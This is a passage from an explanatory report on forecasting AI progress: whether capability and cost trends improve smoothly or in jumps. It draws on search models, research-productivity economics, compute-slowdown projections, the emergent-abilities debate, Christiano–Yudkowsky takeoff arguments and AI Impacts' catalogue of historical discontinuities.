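1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new costs for it and for the other components that it affects, *d* components in all.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back.

If the components are independent (*d* = 1), each follows Muth's random search. After many tries, the likely spread in a single component's cost is about as large as its average. The spread in the total cost of 100 such components is only about 10% of the average, because the variations partly cancel out. Each search is still random, but a record that halves one component's cost lowers the total by only about 0.5%, which is too small to see.

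Connections between components slow progress down, because a change that helps one part often harms another. McNerney and colleagues found that after *t* attempts:

cost ∝ *t* to the power −1/(γ*d*)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γ*d* is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If it is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, a typical figure for real experience curves, and halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts.

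Even a technology with many components can improve in sudden jumps if one of them is a bottleneck. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven components, one of which could improve only through changes that affected at least four components at once. It improved so rarely that it came to dominate the total cost, which stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply whenever that component improved. In another seven-component design, four components tied as the slowest to improve, and costs fell much more steadily. The number of components is therefore a poor predictor of how smoothly costs will fall if a single component accounts for most of the remaining cost. Training efficiency up to 2023 looks closer to the bottleneck case, since the transformer alone supplied most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

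### A steady trend needs growing effort

If the best gains go first, or if records simply become rarer, the same effort buys less progress each year. A trend can stay exponential only if people keep increasing the effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones. With *A* for the level of the technology and *R* for research effort, it amounts to:

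growth rate of *A* = constant × *R* to the power λ ÷ *A* to the power β

When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next proportional gain harder, so the growth rate stays constant only if research effort *R* grows fast enough to offset the rise in *A*. When it does, the technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. Economists call this ratio the return to research.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and found that it fell sharply while research effort rose. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times in roughly four decades, while chip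 density doubled about twenty times, or close to five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. A chart of transistor counts on a logarithmic scale shows a straight line but not the growth in the number of researchers. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to hold growth constant, according to a passage from the article quoted in *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020).

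Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) used a search model to explain a similar pattern in US manufacturing. Research employment had risen for decades without raising productivity growth, and patents per researcher had fallen. In the model, researchers draw techniques from probability distributions, much as they do in Muth's.

According to the OECD, Bloom and colleagues ask whether constant research effort yields constant percentage growth, while some economists argue that a constant absolute gain would be enough to show that ideas are no harder to find. Those economists may be right about ideas, but an exponential forecast assumes constant percentage growth. If a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount every year, the percentage growth rate falls every year and the forecast ends up too high.

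AI's inputs have grown far faster than those of the chip industry. For a rough calculation, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort, a blend of staff and computing power, also triples. That gives a return to research of one, which is much lower than for chips, although the two figures measure effort differently. The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all software improvements, including better training data, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the return would be about two.

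### How AI trends bend when inputs stop growing

Suppose that in some year AI developers stop adding staff and chips. With a return of one and λ and β both equal to 1, the equation has a simple solution. Algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, and now it grows along a straight line:

*A* = 1 + 1.1 × years since the freeze

After five years of frozen inputs, efficiency is 6.5 times its starting level, whereas the old trend would have made it 243 times. A higher return reduces the slowdown but does not prevent it. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year with a return of two (λ = 1, β = 0.5), five years of frozen inputs would produce a 46-fold gain instead of a 100,000-fold one.

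Developers would also lose the growth in training compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This report uses fourfold growth in training compute and threefold gains from algorithms, which multiply to twelvefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute to the power 0.454. At twelvefold growth, the horizon doubles in just over seven months, in line with METR's measurements for 2019 to 2025. The table uses these figures to show how many times longer the horizon becomes.

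| Years later | Inputs keep growing | Growth rate of inputs halves | Inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 280 | 23 | 2.3 |

In the middle column, training compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, and research effort grows 1.7-fold instead of threefold. In the last column, the horizon doubles about once in five years instead of eight times. Neither slowdown assumes that researchers' ideas get worse. The table leaves out research done by AI, which would count as a growing input even if companies stopped hiring.

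Whitfill and colleagues make a similar argument with a simpler model. They assume that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute that companies use for experiments. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their growth rates should be proportional, so halving compute growth should halve the horizon's growth. When they add human researchers to the model and slow only compute growth, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

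They then apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model with a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033, four years later than if the trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for longer or more reliable horizons because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

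The link between compute and the horizon has some direct support. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where training methods vary little. A single slope fitted the data well (an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how efficiently developers had used their compute), but the relationship appeared to flatten for the largest models. Accounting for this flattening increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Because the evidence covers only two families, the proportional rule is more useful for judging the direction and rough size of a slowdown than for dating milestones.

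Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which is difficult to explain with any account that relies heavily on training compute. Its preferred explanation is better data. This does not directly contradict Whitfill and colleagues, because companies use most of their research compute for experiments, and the compute used for experiments may have kept growing.

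Developers may not face a slowdown for some years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is technically possible for compute, algorithms and data to keep growing exponentially until around 2030. Experts disagree about what happens after that, mainly because energy and high-quality data are limited. Forecasters can perhaps assume that these inputs will keep growing through 2028, but a forecast for 2035 depends largely on predicting investment.

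### Large gains that come late

People can work on the best ideas first only if they can judge them in advance. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, contrasts two cases. If every design's value is an independent random draw, inventors can find the good designs only by testing them. If similar designs have similar values, a good researcher can often predict which ones to try.

AI research lies somewhere between these, and its small-scale tests can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. Small-scale tests can also understate a method's value. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about 6-fold when training used 10¹⁵ computing operations, far less than when it used more. Poor settings can hide a method's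 value too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers long thought SGD, a simple training procedure, was inherently worse for transformers than its rival Adam, until a 2025 study found only a very small gap with the right settings.

Some large improvements come late because they depend on other advances. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. The same goes for training models to reason at length. Both became important once models were larger. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models improved results by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. That is a larger gain than most earlier changes to the transformer gave, though researchers had been refining it for about seven years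 by then. The gain came late because training models to reason was not yet useful for most of that time, not because researchers had misjudged the idea.

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes this kind of dependence, treating applied research as a search through a given distribution of techniques and basic research as work that shifts the distribution. The search is more productive the further practice lags behind basic knowledge. With constant effort on both, technology settles into a steady average pace set by the progress of basic knowledge. Progress can therefore continue without growing effort, as long as basic research keeps adding useful ideas to the list at a steady rate. Basic research can also add a large improvement to the list at any time.

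In the NanoGPT speedrun, some gains came late even though the ideas behind them were old. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a record from November 2024 that borrowed a pattern of connections from 2015 computer vision work. It cut training time by 8%, and later records kept building on it. Brunborg's n-gram hints, which caused the jump of October 2026, are a far larger example. Counting short runs of words is simple and is one of the oldest techniques in language modelling, but finding a new use for it was evidently hard, since dozens of contestants had already spent more than two years looking for ways to save a few seconds.

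In Cunningham and Shetty's model, improvements are like apples on a tree, and the low ones are those a particular searcher finds easy to reach. A new kind of searcher, such as an AI agent, can reach apples that people have missed, and its first gains come quickly. The largest improvements therefore tend to come first only among the ideas that current searchers know about, have the resources to test and can already use. When one of those limits loosens, the next gain may be larger than the last.

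### Is AI already a mature technology?

The early steps in a technology are often large. Aeroplanes went from short hops to flights of many kilometres through a few big advances, while airliners now improve modestly from year to year. If AI is already at the airliner's stage, most of its large steps have already happened. People who expect a jump near AGI answer that AGI will be a new technology built on a few key innovations, so its large early steps will come just before AGI arrives rather than decades earlier.

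The case that the field is mature rests partly on how much effort goes into it. Companies spend billions on training models, and most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute. If developers can reach AGI by enlarging and refining current systems, they don't need a new approach. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared the models and training text of 2019 with those of recent years. They found that better text accounted for more of the gains in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, than new model designs did. They consider it naive to conclude that work on models therefore mattered little. Still, their finding supports the case for maturity, because extracting, filtering and selecting text involves many tasks that a field can steadily improve for years.

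Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2012 AlexNet paper that helped start the deep learning boom, disagrees that scaling up is enough. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and another age of research from 2026 onward, give or take a few years. He has a stake in this because he founded a company that competes with much larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. Because they measured so little contribution from small refinements, they suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures.

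The two sides are partly describing different parts of AI. Pretraining a transformer on text looks fairly mature, but training models to reason and to work as agents is only a few years old and has already produced at least one improvement of about a factor of ten. The large early gains from a new method also matter more here than they did for early cars, because developers apply the method to the best models they already have, so the gains can immediately raise the best available performance.

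## Why effort smooths the measures people care about

The argument for extrapolation also assumes that many people are trying to improve the metric. Their effort produces many small gains. When one gain would be very valuable, they also spend more to reach it early, and the extra cost offsets much of the benefit. This should smooth practical metrics even if the technology has a threshold, a point at which a small change in one quantity produces a large change in another.

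### A gun worth a hundred times more

AI Impacts explains the idea with an imaginary gun. Guns currently fire at 100 metres per second, and a little more speed makes them slightly more useful. But a gun that fires just above 500 metres per second is 100 times as useful as one that fires just below. If manufacturers only added a little speed each year at the same cost, buyers would get 100 times as much for their money in the year guns passed 500 metres per second. But customers would pay up to 100 times the usual price for the faster gun, so manufacturers will start making it as soon as they can do so for less than that.

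To put invented numbers on this, suppose an ordinary gun costs $10 and provides 10 units of value, and a fast one provides 1,000 units. The cost of making a fast gun starts at $4,000 and halves every two years. Guns sell at cost, and ordinary guns stay the same.

| Year | Cost of a fast gun | Speed of the best buy | Price of the best buy | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000 | 100 m/s | $10 | 1 |
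| 2 | $2,000 | 100 m/s | $10 | 1 |
| 4 | $1,000 | 500 m/s | $1,000 | 1 |
| 6 | $500 | 500 m/s | $500 | 2 |
| 8 | $250 | 500 m/s | $250 | 4 |
| 10 | $125 | 500 m/s | $125 | 8 |

In year 4 the speed of the best buy jumps by 400 metres per second. At a past rate of 5 metres per second a year, that gain would have taken 80 years. Value per dollar doesn't jump at all. It starts to double every two years, which is a change of slope, and buyers collect the 100-fold gain over the time that costs take to fall 100-fold:

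years to collect the gain = halving time of the cost × log₂(gain)

That is a little over 13 years here. If the cost halved every three months, it would be 20 months, so the practical metric changes gradually only if costs fall gradually.

AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons, the one supporting case it mentions, jumped in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

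The example also depends on each fast gun being expensive to make, as in the table. Suppose instead that the research is expensive, but each fast gun costs only $10 to make once the design exists. Manufacturers would still spend heavily to develop the design early, so the return on their research money might be ordinary. But competition could then push the price down to $10, and buyers would see most of the 100-fold jump. Software is closer to this second case, since copies cost almost nothing. AI models are somewhere in between because they are expensive to develop and also cost money to run.

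### What the argument needs

Effort smooths a practical metric only if people can anticipate the threshold, money can buy progress towards it, and several parties are competing.

If nobody realises that 500 metres per second matters, nobody makes the $1,000 gun. Costs keep falling anyway, and whoever first tries a fast gun in year 10 finds an eightfold improvement in value per dollar. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When its chief executive starts one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. Such a jump can only happen if nobody had been trying to increase sales.

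Spending more money may also fail to speed up progress. The table is based on the assumption that someone could make a fast gun in year 0, at a very high price. But if the design depends on an idea that nobody has had, and hiring more engineers doesn't bring the idea any sooner, no expensive early version exists. If nobody could make the gun at any price last year and it costs $10 this year, every metric jumps.

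Without competition, the seller may keep the gains at first, and buyers may then get them all at once. If only one company can make fast guns, it can still charge nearly $1,000 for one in year 10, when making it costs $125. Buyers get almost none of the improvement until a rival appears, and then the price may fall eightfold.

How much people already spend also matters. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether DeepMind's Go programs broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano had not checked the data, but guessed that progress would look regular if plotted against research spending, which rose as the work passed from single programmers to a large team. He thought a rich newcomer could easily cause a jump in a neglected metric, but would struggle to do so where everyone already spends as much as they can. He estimated that AI research spending was roughly $10 billion a year at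 the time, and expected it to be more like trillions by the time AI was automating that research.

### The slightly worse version comes first

The best-known form of the argument as applied to AI comes from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. It has four steps:

1. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI is easier to build than the real thing.
2. Someone will therefore probably build the slightly worse version earlier.
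3. That version would already be extremely valuable. It would bring almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power.
4. By the time the incredibly powerful AI arrives, weaker AI will already have changed the world a great deal.

Investors supply the effort. Christiano argues that if someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it, because the earlier investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

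The argument depends most on its third step. It is hard to deny that a worse version comes first, but that version might be nearly useless. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with 95% of the technology could easily have less than 10% of the impact.

Christiano proposed testing his view by whether there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output currently grows 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes growth at nearly seven times today's rate, followed by much faster growth.

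The world could fail this test without a jump in anything. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that if AI's part of the economy grows quickly from a tiny base, it may have little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates. Christiano's reply includes a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total almost doubled over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, and the world would pass the test.

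If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes earlier, when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2 and the total from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before, the total grew by only about half. Ordinary growth in human output doesn't make up the difference, so this world fails the test even though AI output grew at a constant exponential rate throughout. The test largely measures how fast AI output grows. If human output grows by 3% a year, a world fails when AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year.

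Christiano accepted much of this. He raised his estimate of the chance of failing the test from 30% to 40–50%, but most of that probability was on worlds that would fail narrowly. He thought the biggest unknown was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, the world would very likely pass. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

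Christiano also expected people and AI to be worth more together than separately, which would make AI's effects show up in output earlier than adding their separate contributions suggests. For instance, AIs might do short tasks while people handle long ones. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this division of labour alone would produce a clear pass. A commenter who thought such benefits negligible called this a crux, and would expect a slow takeoff if persuaded otherwise.

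### Boats, workers and winners

AI Impacts argues that effort can smooth progress even when a threshold looks sharp. Its example is boats, which may improve gradually until one can reach an island that the previous one could not. As with the gun, if the island is valuable, people will make great efforts to get there before it is easy. The first boats to arrive will probably be ones that only make it in good weather, carry hardly any cargo and often sink. The cost of landing a tonne of goods on the island starts out enormous and falls as boats improve. Effort smooths progress much less if nobody knows the island is there, because nobody pays for the dangerous early crossings, and the first boat to find the island may be able to carry a whole settlement.

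A more specific objection is that the value of AI should jump when it overtakes human workers, even if other technologies rarely jump. An AI slightly worse than a person at a job may earn nothing, while one slightly better could take over the job everywhere, and technologies seldom overtake anything as widespread and important as people. AI Impacts replies that people vary a lot in skill and jobs contain many tasks, so an AI overtakes different people at different tasks at different times. Even competition with one person has no sharp threshold, unless an employer must hire either the person or the machine for everything. AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important respect. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that no particular level of AI capability has special significance or an immediate effect on the world.

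Christiano expects the same gradual crossing. In each field, AI's output at some point becomes comparable to people's, and total output then grows noticeably faster because AI's part, which grows faster, has become the larger one. The pace after that depends on how long AI takes to become twice as useful, which Christiano guessed was about a year rather than weeks.

But a machine can take over some jobs only once it is acceptable at every part of them. By the time a self-driving car is allowed to drive alone, it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts answers that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation, so the quality of navigation won't jump when self-driving cars arrive. It admits that this isn't always possible. If a computer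 reacts very fast but can't yet drive safely, there is no obvious way for a human driver to use its speed.

Rapid copying can amplify a jump at the worker threshold that would have happened anyway, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. A company that has one AI good enough for a job can soon run a million copies of it. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player, which anyone can install at once but which replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

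The last human in a process might also be a bottleneck. If an AI takes one hour to do a job and a human takes another nine to check it, removing the check makes the whole process ten times as fast. Christiano answers that companies would not wait until the check added nothing. Most would have dropped it long before it slowed the work tenfold for a 5% better result, so people should be making only a modest difference by the time they leave. This does not apply to a check that people keep for other reasons, such as a legal requirement. Christiano thinks a very abrupt takeoff is likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day become willing.

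In some contests only the winner collects anything. If ten equally good companies compete for a $100 million prize, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and might spend up to $10 million, so together they might spend the full value of the prize. The average return on research is then unremarkable, but one company suddenly receives $100 million. Effort smooths the field's average return but not the winner's position, which is what people care about in a contest for military dominance.

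Christiano replies that such prizes are rarely all-or-nothing. If a very powerful AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have built a weaker AI earlier and for less money, gained a large military advantage, and used it to take what the slower project had. This is persuasive if military power increases steadily with the quality of the AI, but not if the weaker AI confers no real advantage, because then nobody has a reason to settle for it.

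### All-or-nothing scoring

A threshold can also come from the way people score a task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent and the AI never corrects them, then:

chance of success = *p* to the power 100

The AI succeeds 0.003% of the time at 90% reliability per step and 37% of the time at 99%. The table shows an AI whose error rate per step halves every year.

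| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Success on the 100-step task | Steps it can do with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.6% | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8% | 27 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 28% | 55 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 53% | 111 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 73% | 221 |

The third column barely changes for a year or more and then rises quickly, while the last column doubles every year. The last column is much like METR's time horizon, but measured in steps instead of human working time. A horizon can therefore grow exponentially even when success at any single long task seems to appear suddenly.

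This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collected dozens of examples. In one, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Four- and five-digit additions and subtractions needed about 14 times as much compute as three-digit ones.

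Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed sudden jumps in language models' performance to the way tests are scored. A model writes its answer in tokens (short pieces of text), and a test that requires an exact match gives no credit if one token is wrong. If a five-token answer needs every token right, raising the accuracy per token from 50% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 59%. Scoring by the share of correct tokens would show a rise from 50% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

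They also blamed small samples. An AI that succeeds 0.003% of the time will almost certainly score zero on a test of a thousand questions, the same as an AI that can't do the task at all.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that exact-match scoring might disguise steady improvement, and found that loss on six of their tasks was already falling in small models whose scores had not improved. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because some multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers, also showed sudden gains.

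Later critics examined the multiple-choice cases, for which one smooth metric is the Brier score. It penalises a model according to how far its stated probabilities are from the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that this score can improve while a model learns nothing about the questions. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that always puts 100% on the same option averages a penalty of about 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, although neither knows anything about the questions. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper also concludes that some abilities appear only after pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when continuous metrics are used.

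Other evidence suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the choice of metric doesn't adequately explain emergence on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores, but reports that several continuous measures, such as the length of the words a model writes, change abruptly at the same time.

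A forecaster needs more than smooth improvement in some underlying quantity. Wei and colleagues noted that they could not predict from their loss measurements the scale at which an ability would appear. In one case they describe, GPT-3, given one worked example, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its basic design was the problem and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute. Nobody could have directed effort at that threshold, because the people closest to it misjudged where it was.

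Partial credit may also be the wrong measure of usefulness. A customer who wants a working program won't pay 90% of the price for one that fails because of a single error. In that case, the jump from 0.003% to 37% is a real jump in usefulness, even though the skill behind it grew gradually.

But effort can often soften such a jump. If a person can find and fix each error in five minutes, the 100-step task needs about 50 minutes of human help when the AI is 90% reliable per step, 25 minutes at 95% and five at 99%. The human time needed to finish the task falls steadily, while the AI's unaided score jumps.

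Open problems in mathematics are scored all-or-nothing, since a proof with a gap that nobody can fill is not a proof. Each solution is therefore a sudden event, even if the AI that found it improved gradually. The total number solved can still climb quite regularly if there are many open problems whose proofs have very different lengths. Suppose 40 problems need between 50 and 100 steps, 40 more need between 100 and 200, and so on. If the longest proof an AI can find doubles in length every year, it would solve about 40 more problems each year. A forecaster would then do better to predict the number solved than the date a famous problem is solved.

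When a computer can check proofs, a developer can also generate many attempts and keep one that is correct. If an attempt at a 100-step proof costs $100 and attempts are independent, the expected cost of a correct proof is about $3.8 million at 90% reliability per step, $17,000 at 95% and $270 at 99%. A company willing to pay for many attempts can therefore get the result years before a single attempt is likely to work. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and if every attempt lacks the same key idea, making more of them won't help.

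### Benchmarks where researchers stop at the record

Effort can make a curve smooth for a less reassuring reason. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt looks at the best results on ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs. These results had improved smoothly for about seven years, although he could list only around ten kinds of advance that mattered, including more compute.

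One of these was batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a neural network at a steady scale during training. Greenblatt considers it a fairly large advance and expects that removing it from current models would harm them greatly, even after retuning. Yet in the paper that introduced it, the method lowered the record error rate for labelling photographs only from 4.94% to 4.82%, which removed about one error in forty. A photograph counts as an error when the right label is not among the program's five best guesses.

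Greenblatt's explanation is that the researchers probably stopped improving their system once it beat the record. A new record gets a paper noticed, and a bigger margin takes more work for little extra credit. Other people then get the rest of the idea's value in later papers by combining it with their own changes. Residual connections, which let signals skip over layers of a network, seem to have been an exception because they made it easy to beat the record by a wide margin.

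If this is right, smooth progress on a benchmark doesn't show that the ideas behind it were small. One commenter on the post thought these incentives differ little from those that will apply just before AGI, when a great many people will be working hard for even tiny improvements. Another agreed that researchers' incentives add points to the curve, but doubted that this makes a jump at the end less likely.

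Greenblatt warns that incentives could be very different in fields with much more investment. A company that earns more from every further improvement has no reason to stop at 4.82%, so it would keep tuning before release. An idea as important as batch normalisation could then produce nearly all of its improvement on the benchmark in one step.

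## What the history of technology shows

Practical metrics may climb steadily because they benefit from many separate improvements, early large gains and heavy effort. If so, past jumps should have occurred mostly in metrics that lacked at least one of these. Since 2015, AI Impacts has been collecting examples of historical jumps, which allow a rough check. Other researchers have extended the cost trends of dozens of technologies, using only the data available to forecasters at the time, and measured how far off the resulting forecasts were.

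### Ten jumps worth more than a century

AI Impacts gathered candidates from its own staff, from online searches and from members of the public, to whom it offered a bounty. For each candidate, researchers looked for metrics with enough historical data, then compared every data point with an extrapolation of the earlier ones. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. (The summary by Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, says 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

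In these trends, 63 events caused 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. Ten of the events put a metric more than a century ahead of a trend clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

| Year | Event | Metric | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | The ship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
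| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
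| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBCO | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Of the other 53 events, five caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The remaining 48 departed from trends too short, noisy or patchy for the departure to be very surprising. Much of the data is unreliable. Grace expects many small errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten large jumps.

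### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. That year, a company finished laying a telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours to transmit, partly because the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer raised the voltage, which ruined the insulation after only about 400 messages.

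AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* bases its comparison on a 140-character message. At the speed of the Queen's message, about six words an hour, that would take around four hours, instead of nine days by ship. But the size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the message. Grace calculates that anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Engineers built up to the Atlantic cable with shorter ones. Naval Gazing (2026) describes earlier cables from England to Ireland, Belgium and Holland, and three attempts to link Sardinia with Algeria that all ended a few miles short of the African coast. Working cables could keep getting longer without speeding up transatlantic messages until one crossed the whole ocean. Someone tracking cable lengths would therefore have been less surprised by the 1858 cable than someone tracking message speeds.

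The next working cable came eight years later. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support after the first failure. An attempt in 1865 also failed when the cable snapped with more than a thousand miles laid. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts, put in a lot of his own money and kept raising more. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought the link forward by years. The 1866 cable lasted, and The Durango Herald reports that it was profitable right away.

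The 1866 jump is some evidence against the argument that practical metrics improve smoothly, since customers clearly wanted fast short messages and paid for them. But very few people were trying to provide them across the Atlantic, and a cable that stopped halfway was worthless.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looked at a broader measure, how much information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers, and found no jump of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. A very slow cable scores higher on this metric if it is longer, but crossing an ocean adds nothing beyond the distance. AI Impacts has since found errors in this work but doesn't expect them to change the conclusion.

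### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. In 1945 the plutonium bomb Fat Man was about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the bomb about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend. Fat Man is still more than 3,000 years ahead of a linear trend, or of an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder.

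The cost of explosive power shows no such leap. AI Impacts made these rough estimates, with the early prices converted to 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost of the power of one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned US nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

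The early nuclear bombs seem to have delivered somewhat less explosive power per dollar than TNT. However, the cost figures for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, so a finished conventional bomb would have cost more. Nuclear explosive power later became about 40 times cheaper, but this took nearly seventy years.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out a more serious gap in the comparison, which is that it leaves out the cost of delivery. A nuclear bomb needs one plane, while conventional bombs of the same total power need many, and the planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs. At ten tons a plane, for example, 20,000 tons of TNT would take 2,000 flights. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen suddenly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

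Nuclear weapons do not fit AI Impacts' example of an imaginary fast gun, which manufacturers build as soon as it is barely worth its price. Grace notes that a few years before 1945 even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible, so nobody was putting off building them until costs fell. Once governments took the idea seriously, it seemed worth a significant share of national output. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* likewise concludes that nuclear weapons were already worth building by the time people discovered them. The similar cost per ton may therefore be due more to luck than to effort, which makes this case weaker support for the argument than it first appears.

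### The *Great Eastern*

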